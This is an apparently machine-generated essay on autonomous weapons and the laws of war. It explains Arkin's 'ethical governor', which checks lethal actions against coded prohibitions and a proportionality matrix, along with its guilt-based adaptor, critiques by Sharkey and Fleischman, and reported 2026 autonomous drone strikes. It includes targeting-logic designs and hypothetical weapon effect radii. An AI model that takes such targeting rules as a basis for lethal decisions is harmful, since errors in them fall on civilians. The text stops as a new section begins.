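# The limits of rule-based machine ethics for autonomous weapons, and the place of human decision

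## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and rule-based machine ethics

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and enemy radars, and in the 2020s they began to fit cheap drones with software that recognises targets. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict and bind whoever uses such a weapon, just as they bind whoever fires a rifle. But the diplomats who drafted those laws had in mind people who look at a situation and decide what to do.

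Some researchers hope to close that gap with rule-based machine ethics, which tries to make a machine act rightly by giving it explicit, formally stated rules. The best-known military version is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them. Some critics cite theorems about what no computer program can do, while others argue that applying the law takes judgment that no list of rules contains. Both camps have to say which parts of a decision to kill must remain with humans if anyone is to be held accountable for it.

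### What makes a weapon autonomous

Much of the debate uses wording close to that of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department counts a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking it. The definition does not depend on what the weapon looks like or how intelligent it is, and the Turkish outlet A News points out that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a very similar definition. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the committee takes it to mean that the user does not choose, or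 even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

A remotely piloted drone therefore falls outside the definition, because its crew, however far away, picks the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets to an officer also falls outside it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same article describes a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The definition does not settle whether a hurried officer who accepts nearly every recommendation has really selected a target.

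Homing missiles are hard to classify. The American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, uses its own radar to find its target after launch, but a pilot has already chosen which aircraft to shoot at. Horowitz (2016) remarks in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that if homing alone counted as selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed since the Second World War. The Department of Defense deals with this by calling a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model is selecting its own target.

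Even this distinction becomes unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* presents a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a person chose what they hit.

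The directive also excludes some weapons by fiat, including mines and cyber weapons, even though a mine also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. Its wording may change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to review and update it within 90 days. Its terms have spread well beyond the military. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

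### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. One example is the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone whose crew flies it and fires its missiles from the ground.

A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Horowitz's example is the close-in weapon system, a gun that more than two dozen militaries have for defending ships and bases. Normally an operator picks out the incoming missiles or aircraft and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer selects the targets and fires, and can end it with an override switch. The Department of Defense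 classes such weapons as "operator-supervised" but still counts them as autonomous.

A human who is out of the loop plays no part after launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a certain type of enemy radar, then dives into it. The person who launches it knows what type of target it will hit and roughly where, but does not choose the particular radar.

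The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used at least as much as the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, builds a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole attack mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, which would put the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The labels also aren't binding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, stresses that US policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

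### What is known about their use in 2026

The best-documented autonomous attack on people took place on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone struck the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Hindustan Times, operators had launched it with several others towards a petrol station 14 km behind the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and the software most likely chose the station's propane tanks as the target, then missed. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside two of the drones, a model that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research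 institute, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The physical evidence is good, but the people who examined it work for, or with, one side in the war, and the intended target is inferred.

The evidence for earlier cases is weaker. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this for full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use "last-mile" autonomy, in which a person designates the target and software steers the final seconds, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September, and that a human makes the decision to use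 the technology. In mid-2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no direct official denial. Autonomous attacks are no longer hypothetical, as they largely were when Horowitz wrote in 2016, but nobody can say with confidence how common they are, because outsiders often cannot tell how much a person was involved in a given strike.

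### What the law asks of an attacker

Three duties come up throughout the debate. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Whether propane tanks at a petrol station meet that test depends on who draws fuel there and for what, not on the tanks' shape in a camera image.

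Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no figure or ratio for weighing the harm against the advantage. Proportionality is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, regardless of what happened afterwards.

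Article 57 requires precautions in attack, the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

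The Harpy is a simple machine, but it is hard to fit into this scheme. An enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target, so the weapon may satisfy the requirement of distinction. But Horowitz observes that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. It cannot weigh the harm to the children against the value of destroying the radar, or call off its dive to spare them. Whoever launches it must make those judgements beforehand, by choosing an area and a time in which no radar is likely to be in such a place.

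In addition to the law, armed forces have rules of engagement, which are their own orders on when and how their members may use force in a given mission. These can be stricter than the law, for reasons of policy or diplomacy, but they can never permit what the law forbids. The law might allow an attack on an armed truck at a crossroads, while that week's rules of engagement forbid firing within 500 metres of a mosque without a general's approval. The Department of Defense requires those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow both. The rules of engagement look easier to program than the law, since they often include distances, lists and named approvals, but they change from mission to mission, so somebody has to keep updating the code.

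### Written rules and learned behaviour

A programmer can control a machine with explicit rules, such as one that tells it to attack the source of any radar signal with a particular frequency and pulse pattern. Anyone who reads the code can see what the machine will do with a given input. Engineers can instead train a neural network by showing it thousands of labelled images, while a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. No line of code in the network defines the objects it learns to recognise. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes drones trained this way to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person".

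This limits what investigators can learn from a drone's wreckage. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the software in the Zaporizhzhia case was unencrypted and investigators could read the object-recognition code. From such code, they can establish what the designers wanted the drone to attack. It is much harder to establish which features of an image lead a network to apply a label, or how it will label a scene unlike any in its training.

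A machine can also continue learning after the engineers have finished. The philosopher Dominique Lambert, writing in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, distinguishes machines that act within a fixed program from "innovative" ones, which form new categories from what they encounter or rewrite their own code. People keep what he calls indirect supervision over a machine with a fixed program, because they set the area and the range of permitted actions beforehand, and the machine selects the particular act. They may lose even this indirect supervision over an innovative machine.

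Rule-based machine ethics needs a language for its rules, and ordinary logic is not quite enough because it describes what is the case. Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave its modern form in 1951, adds operators for what ought to be. If A stands for an act, O A means that A is obligatory. F A means that A is forbidden, and is shorthand for O ¬A, an obligation not to do A. P A means that A is permitted, that is, not forbidden. O A does not imply A, since agents sometimes break their duties. In the standard system it does imply P A, since nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

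Here is a rule that such a weapon might carry. Let A(x) mean that the weapon fires at object x. Let V(x) mean that its software has classified x as an enemy armoured vehicle, Z(x) that x lies inside the zone the commander has set, and C(x) that its sensors have detected a civilian within 100 metres of x. Then, for every x:

¬V(x) ∨ ¬Z(x) ∨ C(x) → F A(x)

This rule forbids firing at x if x is not a recognised enemy vehicle, is outside the zone, or has a civilian near it. If an enemy tank is inside the zone with a farmer 60 metres away, C(x) is true, so the weapon must hold fire. If the farmer leaves and the crew climb out with their hands up, none of the three conditions is met, so the rule does not forbid firing, although the law protects people who surrender. The programmer has to think of that case and add a rule for it. If the mission orders also include O A(x) for every tank in the zone,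 then when the farmer is present the weapon has both a duty to fire and a duty not to. The standard logic treats this as a contradiction, from which a classical reasoner can derive anything, so the programmer must also specify which rule takes priority.

A further difficulty is that the truth values of V and C come from sensors and, in most modern designs, from a learned classifier. If the classifier labels an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, the weapon can obey the rule exactly and still kill the patients. Explicit rules and learned behaviour will therefore often be combined in the same machine, and a proof that the rules are sound does not cover the learned behaviour.

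### Causing, being to blame and being liable

Suppose an autonomous weapon sets an ambulance on fire and people die. The weapon caused the deaths, and so did the officer who launched it and perhaps the contractor who mislabelled some training images two years before. Causing harm requires neither fault nor a mind, since even a landslide can cause deaths.

Moral responsibility is narrower, because to blame people for a harm, we normally have to show that they had some control over what happened and that they knew, or should have known, what they were risking. The weapon is an artificial agent in the sense that it perceives, chooses among actions and acts, but this doesn't settle whether anyone could sensibly blame it. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, of the Holy See's mission to the UN in Geneva, deny that anyone could, arguing in their editorial to Lambert's essays that a machine is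 a set of circuits and can never truly answer for an act. Most people would agree about today's weapons, whether or not they think the same will be true of all future machines.

Legal liability depends on the applicable law and does not always match blame. Criminal courts generally require proof of intent or something close to it, so a careless officer may deserve blame and escape conviction. Under vicarious liability, civil law sometimes makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even when the employer was not at fault. Horowitz considers applying vicarious liability to autonomous weapons, along with a rule that would hold commanders responsible for a robot's crimes as they are for their unit's. He acknowledges that punishing a commander looks unfair if the machine malfunctions through no fault of the commander. A harm may also result in no liability. When an American Patriot missile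 battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction, even though Horowitz does not consider the Patriot a fully autonomous weapon.

A coded rule bears on the first of these relations. It may stop a weapon from causing some harms, and how many depends on logic, engineering and the content of the law. It cannot by itself make anyone answerable for the harms that remain, because that depends on what people knew, chose and could still prevent. The rest of the dispute is therefore about whether rules can make a weapon act rightly and what people must still decide.

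## The case for programming the laws of war into a weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, claims that a machine could eventually apply the laws of war better than soldiers do, because frightened, angry and grieving people often break the law in combat. He does not claim that a machine could apply them perfectly. In the late 2000s he and his students built a prototype of the ethical governor to show how a weapon might check its own attacks.

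### Soldiers as the standard

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them. His main concern is whether those robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in their place. He lists many reasons, drawn from military and historical writing, why troops commit war crimes. Units that have lost many friends want revenge. Commanders are replaced too quickly to lead well, orders are vague, recruits are young and badly trained, and troops use dehumanizing names for the enemy. Some soldiers enjoy the power of killing. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law amid the horror of a battlefield, even after training.

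His most concrete evidence comes from Iraq. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, recounts how a team of Army experts studied the mental health of American troops there between August and October 2006. Commanders in Iraq had asked the team to look at ethical behaviour as well, which no earlier team had done, so that the Army could improve its training. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. Arkin takes these figures, among others, from its final report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006):

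| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third would allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating people as those with little anger, and troops who had lost a team member also reported more violations. The U.S.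 Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* matches Arkin's figures for mistreatment, respect for noncombatants and torture.

But these figures come from a questionnaire, and they measure soldiers' attitudes and admitted acts of assault and vandalism. They do not measure how often soldiers shot civilians they mistook for fighters, which is the mistake a targeting machine would most need to avoid.

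The survey also suggests a more conventional remedy. A third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants, and better leadership might change that. Congress told the Department of Defense to plan for better ethics training, and the department responded with *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Arkin doubts that training can do enough. He may be right, but a single survey is not enough evidence to show it.

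### Why a machine might do better

Arkin gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls, and it could combine data from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report any crimes they commit, and its presence might deter some crimes.

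Of these arguments, the one about self-preservation depends least on future technology. Even Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, accepts that a robot has a distinct advantage when it enters a room, because it can wait for someone to shoot first. But a robot that a soldier steers by radio has the same advantage. The argument therefore supports taking soldiers out of the room, but letting the machine choose the targets needs a further argument. Arkin would reply that remote crews also make bad decisions, and he cites press reports that blamed American drone operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

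A machine's lack of emotion has drawbacks as well as benefits. Arkin cites a study that found half of F-86 fighter pilots in the Korean War never fired their guns. He treats this as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight, but a machine without rage would also lack whatever held those pilots back, so all its restraint would have to come from its rules.

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the climbing passenger jet for a fighter diving to attack. Fleischman reads the disaster as a warning about software, and considers a design error in the ships' radar network one of the principal causes. The network gave the airliner a label that it had used within the previous hour for a friendly fighter coming in to land. A machine given the same wrong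 label would have needed another source of data to catch the mistake.

The U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot* quotes Arkin telling Army researchers that "we should not create robot armies even if it were possible", because people need to be on the battlefield to understand how horrible war is. Arkin (2015) would limit autonomous weapons to special tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He calls this "bounded morality", meaning that the machine has to behave well only in the situations its designers planned for. He would also use the weapons only in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians.

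This restriction makes the engineering more plausible, but it weakens the comparison with soldiers. The survey covers American troops in Iraq, who were fighting insurgents among civilians, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude his robots. To show that robots would do better in the wars he has in mind, he would need to know how often soldiers break the law in those wars, and the Iraq figures don't show that.

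Arkin thinks there might be a moral duty to use robots in war if they obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers do. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* models this duty on the position of the campaign group Human Rights Watch that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided munitions. Not everyone agrees that fewer deaths would be enough to justify using such robots. Nobody has yet made a robot that obeys the law more reliably than soldiers, and until someone does, Arkin supports a moratorium on deployment, though not a permanent ban.

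### How the governor checks an attack

The US Army Research Office funded the governor with a three-year, $300,000 grant that Arkin proposed in 2006. He told Communications of the ACM that this was far less than any of his earlier defence grants. His team spent the first year asking soldiers, roboticists and policymakers what they thought of lethal robots, the second designing the system, and the third building and testing a prototype.

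The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, called ρ, and the governor stands between that software and the hardware that would carry the action out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe its task in terms of sets. Let P be the set of all the robot's possible responses, and let P<sub>l-unethical</sub> be the set of lethal responses that break its constraints. Every response that reaches the weapons must satisfy

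ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

If the proposed action fails this condition, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, or with an acceptable alternative.

A constraint is a small record in a database. The prototype's rule about cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
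| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field, classification, sorts constraints into classes so that the software can process them in order. The descriptions let people find out why the robot held its fire. The logical form is a formula in ordinary propositional logic that determines whether the rule applies. If the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark, the formula is true and the attack would break the prohibition. The word "prohibition" in the type field serves the same purpose as F in deontic logic.

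The design stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory because they stay the same from mission to mission, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. It stores the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.

The robot must classify what it detects before it can apply any of these rules. Its perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each relevant class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can move closer or look from another angle to raise its certainty. For example, if τ is 0.95 and the robot is 0.80 certain that a man is a combatant, it must hold fire. If its certainty rises to 0.95, it may go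 on to the next test. Even if its certainties are accurate, one in twenty people it classifies as combatants with 0.95 certainty will not be combatants.

The checks run only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has assumed responsibility. The governor then applies its tests in a fixed order. If the target is certain enough, it looks at the prohibitions, and all of them must be false. It then looks at the obligations, and at least one must be true. Last, it searches for a way to attack that keeps civilian harm within limits. Writing C<sub>F</sub> for the active prohibitions and C<sub>O</sub> for the active obligations, the robot may fire only if

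λ ≥ τ, and every c in C<sub>F</sub> is false, and some c in C<sub>O</sub> is true, and the search for a proportionate attack succeeds.

Ranking prohibitions above obligations removes the contradiction between the duty to fire at a tank and the duty to spare the farmer beside it. No obligation can override the prohibition on harming the farmer, so the robot holds its fire.

If any test fails, the governor sends a suppression message to a component called the lethality permitter, which blocks the attack. The robot resumes its mission and reports which constraint prevented the attack to its planning software and the human operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies it as a noncombatant and requests that friendly forces take a prisoner. This covers the tank crew with their hands up, but only if the robot can recognise the gesture.

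The governor therefore suppresses attacks by default. This makes it stricter than the law in one respect, because it blocks any attack that no order requires, even if the law permits it. How much this restrains the robot depends on how broadly officers write the orders. One obligation in the prototype reads "Enemy convoys must be engaged", and under a rule like that the test will stop very few attacks on convoys.

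### Choosing a weapon and counting the harm

The last test follows what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls the principle of double intention. An attacker must aim only at the military target and must also deliberately try to reduce harm to civilians. The governor is meant to reduce that harm by comparing weapons and the points from which the aircraft could release them.

Arkin's team gave a simulated drone a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two kinds of 500-pound bomb, the GBU-12 and the GBU-38. For three of these weapons, the following values apply to an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

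| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius for noncombatants is always twice that for combatants, which builds in some caution. For the GBU-12 it comes to about 600 metres.

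The search starts with the most effective weapon. For each release point from which that weapon would destroy the target, the software checks the prohibitions again and estimates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties of every kind. It keeps the permitted point with the lowest total. It then checks the expected civilian harm against a matrix, which sets the most harm allowed at each level of military necessity from 1 to 5:

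| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is too great, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons to try, there is no attack.

The designers call the numbers in both tables hypothetical, so it is fairer to criticise the structure around the numbers than the numbers themselves. At level 5, the matrix permits high collateral damage regardless of the amount, so only the prohibitions can still stop the attack.

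The search also stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. If the GBU-12 passes, the software never checks whether a Hellfire would have killed fewer civilians, even though the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. A commander might sometimes be right to prefer a bomb with a 90% chance of success to a missile with a 20% chance, but the software doesn't compare them.

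### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In both cases they describe in detail, an unmanned aircraft hunts enemy forces along a set route and may attack only inside two "kill zones". One zone contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building. The aircraft's ordinary control software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so any restraint must come from the governor.

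In the cemetery case, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the control software proposes an attack. The governor records in a shared memory, called the evidence blackboard, that the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is inside the kill zone, and is near a cultural landmark, since the designers count a cemetery as one. Both halves of the cultural-property formula are now true, so the prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

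The soldiers were spared because the prohibition applies to the place, not the funeral. It would not have protected the same mourners on an open road, where the governor would have gone on to check for an obligation to attack them and search for a proportionate way to do it.

In the harder convoy case, the aircraft finds enemy vehicles with the hospital close by to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack as such, and the order to engage convoys creates the obligation to attack. The governor then searches for a release point. It rejects points from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects points from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that much harm. Eventually it finds a point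 that spares both buildings. No available point avoids civilian casualties altogether, and the governor permits the release even though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

That result depends on the convoy's military necessity rating. The designers rate such targets as 2, which they call "relatively low" when setting up the two cases, but they call the necessity "moderate" when describing the convoy attack. Level 2 allows low collateral damage and level 3 allows medium, so the attack could go ahead at either level. At level 1, the possible deaths in the taxi would have been enough to stop it. Whether the taxi's passengers live therefore depends on a number that a human assigns, as Arkin explained to Weng in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017).

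### What the simulations took for granted

Both cases show that the software follows its rules when it has correct information. In the simulation, the aircraft's data correctly identify the people as enemy soldiers and the building as a hospital. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that telling targets apart this reliably was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They assume that better sensors, faster computers and data from across the battlefield will eventually make it possible. When they published the design, they had also not yet decided how to weigh outside intelligence about a target.

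Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, and the Russian drones of 2026 ran it on a small commercial computer. But a label such as "person" or "military truck" isn't enough to decide whether an attack is lawful. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a soldier lying still may be wounded or taking aim.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012), a professor of artificial intelligence who wants autonomous weapons banned, calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems, which nobody has built. By itself it can't tell a wheelchair from a tank. He overstates his case in saying that it has no inference engine, since the prototype contains a simple one, written in the programming language Lisp. But that engine draws inferences only from the assertions on the blackboard,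 so his main objection, that the governor depends on other systems for its information, still holds.

Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for it. If 200 children are in a school near the target, a better choice of bomb may kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve. The search for a release point addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, the governor looks up an answer in the matrix, after people have decided how important the target is and how much harm each level of importance allows.

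Arkin, who has called the work "baby-steps", told Weng that nobody could yet capture all the laws of war in code, that his team had coded only the rules relevant to narrow missions, and that they never intended the prototype for the field. His work shows that software can apply a certain kind of rule. The team did not measure how often the governor fails with imperfect sensors, or compare it with soldiers facing the same scenarios, so the simulations do not test his central claim that robots would do better than people.

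### Guilt, patient care and proof

The team's later work made small changes to the governor and added a component for handling mistakes. In the 2009 version, the main algorithm went straight from searching for a proportionate attack to "engage target", though a separate routine could still stop the attack if the search failed. Arkin and colleagues later wrote this check into the main algorithm, which now explicitly forbids engagement if proportionality cannot be achieved. They also decided that first-order predicate logic was enough for military rules, because the law and orders are fairly clear about what they forbid and require. They would keep deontic logic for subtler settings such as health care.

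The new component, the "ethical adaptor", reduces the robot's firepower after unexpected harm. The robot estimates the civilian harm before it fires and assesses the damage afterwards. If the damage is worse than expected, a variable called guilt goes up. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to this number. For robot i in situation j,

Guilt<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

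Here β<sub>j</sub> is a weighted total of the harm, θ<sub>i</sub> is a threshold for that robot, and a<sub>j</sub> is a factor between 0 and 1 that can be lower for more important missions. Guilt never falls during a mission, and as it rises, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first. At maximum guilt, it is blocked from firing until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the block and takes responsibility.

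In one simulation, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will die. The strike kills two civilians and badly damages a civilian building. The two deaths add 1 point each, underestimating civilian casualties adds 50, and underestimating damage to buildings adds 25, for a total of 77. Multiplying this by a<sub>j</sub>, which is 0.75 for a mission of middling importance, gives about 58 out of a maximum of 100, before any adjustment for the threshold.

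The team admits that the weights are arbitrary, but they show that the design penalizes unpredicted deaths much more than predicted ones. If the helicopter had correctly predicted the two deaths and the mission's importance had allowed them, they would have added only 2 points. The same mistake also restrains the robot less on an important mission, because a<sub>j</sub> is lower. The adaptor may help correct a robot whose estimates are too optimistic, but only after people have died and only if someone can count the deaths.

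By 2017, Arkin's group had adapted the governor for health care. People with Parkinson's disease can lose the ability to move their faces, and their carers may misread them as cold or indifferent. The new version, called the intervening ethical governor, uses rules from occupational therapy guides and has a robot step in when, for example, patient and carer start shouting at each other. The group was testing it on people aged 50 or over and planned to test it on patients next. The military version was never tested with real people, and the health care tests did not involve decisions about whom to kill. Arkin told Weng that the military project had ended around 2010 and that his team had deliberately kept machine learning out of the weapon because they feared it would start to generalise about targets in the field.

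Formal verification gives stronger assurance than simulation because engineers prove that a program has a required property in every possible case. The prototype's prohibitions suit this method because each is a finite formula about statements that are either true or false. With 20 such statements, a computer can check all 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations and confirm that the governor never approves an attack when a prohibition is true, which two staged scenarios can't establish. But the proof does not cover the perception software. If that software fails to report a hospital, a verified governor will still approve bombing it.

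### The charge that the research is a smokescreen

Some critics think the governor does harm even as a laboratory exercise, because it provides an ethical smokescreen for weapons that armies want for other reasons. Fleischman asks why public agencies pay for such research, and suggests that it may serve as a "salve to the consciences" of scientists who know their work is destructive. He compares the governor with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-shield project from which computer scientist David Parnas publicly withdrew, and urges his colleagues to condemn Arkin's project too.

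Sharkey is more concerned with the words used to describe such robots. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program labels such as "UNDERSTAND" that describe what a programmer hopes the code will do rather than what it does. Sharkey thinks "ethical" and "humane" are such labels. He imagines a care home whose owner lets the residents freeze to save money, until the authorities make him install a thermostat with a fixed, safe setting. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because the people who required it made the moral decision. In his view, the same is true of a robot programmed with rules.

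Sharkey also gives an example of the smokescreen. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in an article against a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote that leading roboticists were developing algorithms for distinction and proportionality, but the only roboticist they cited was Arkin. Sharkey objects that Arkin discusses both principles but was not doing research on either. That is a little harsh, since the search for a release point addresses the easy part of proportionality. Sharkey is right about distinction, because the governor's design takes it for granted.

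Arkin has not replied to the charge in those terms, but his general defence covers much of it. He told other researchers in 2015 that if their work has any value, someone will eventually put it into a military system. On this view, turning down defence money does not free them from responsibility, and it is better to work on restraint than to leave the weapons to people who don't care about it. He would also accept a ban if the technology proved unable to reduce civilian casualties. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020), he still argued that robots could monitor the conduct of everyone on the battlefield.

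Fleischman's suspicion about motives is hard to test, and what is known of Arkin's conduct counts against it. He published his doubts, asked for a moratorium and received a small grant from an army he found only mildly interested. But his work could serve as a smokescreen whatever his motives. Anderson and Waxman could cite a simulation as progress towards lawful robots without any encouragement from him, and a weapons maker could do the same. His moratorium would remove much of the danger, since nobody could justify deploying a weapon by promising a governor that did not yet work. The Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 bear out his prediction that armies would use such weapons anyway, but not his hope that the weapons would spare civilians.

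## What mathematical logic proves about a machine's moral choices

In the simulations of the ethical governor, the aircraft had correct facts about the hospital, the taxi and the convoy. Critics usually object that a weapon on a real battlefield would not have such facts. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a situation in which a robot has all the facts and one of its two options is clearly better, and proves that no program can pick the better option in every case. The proof is sound, but it concerns a kind of question that does not arise for most weapons.

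### Four trolley cases

Englert and colleagues argue from four versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway railway trolley will hit some people unless somebody diverts it towards others.

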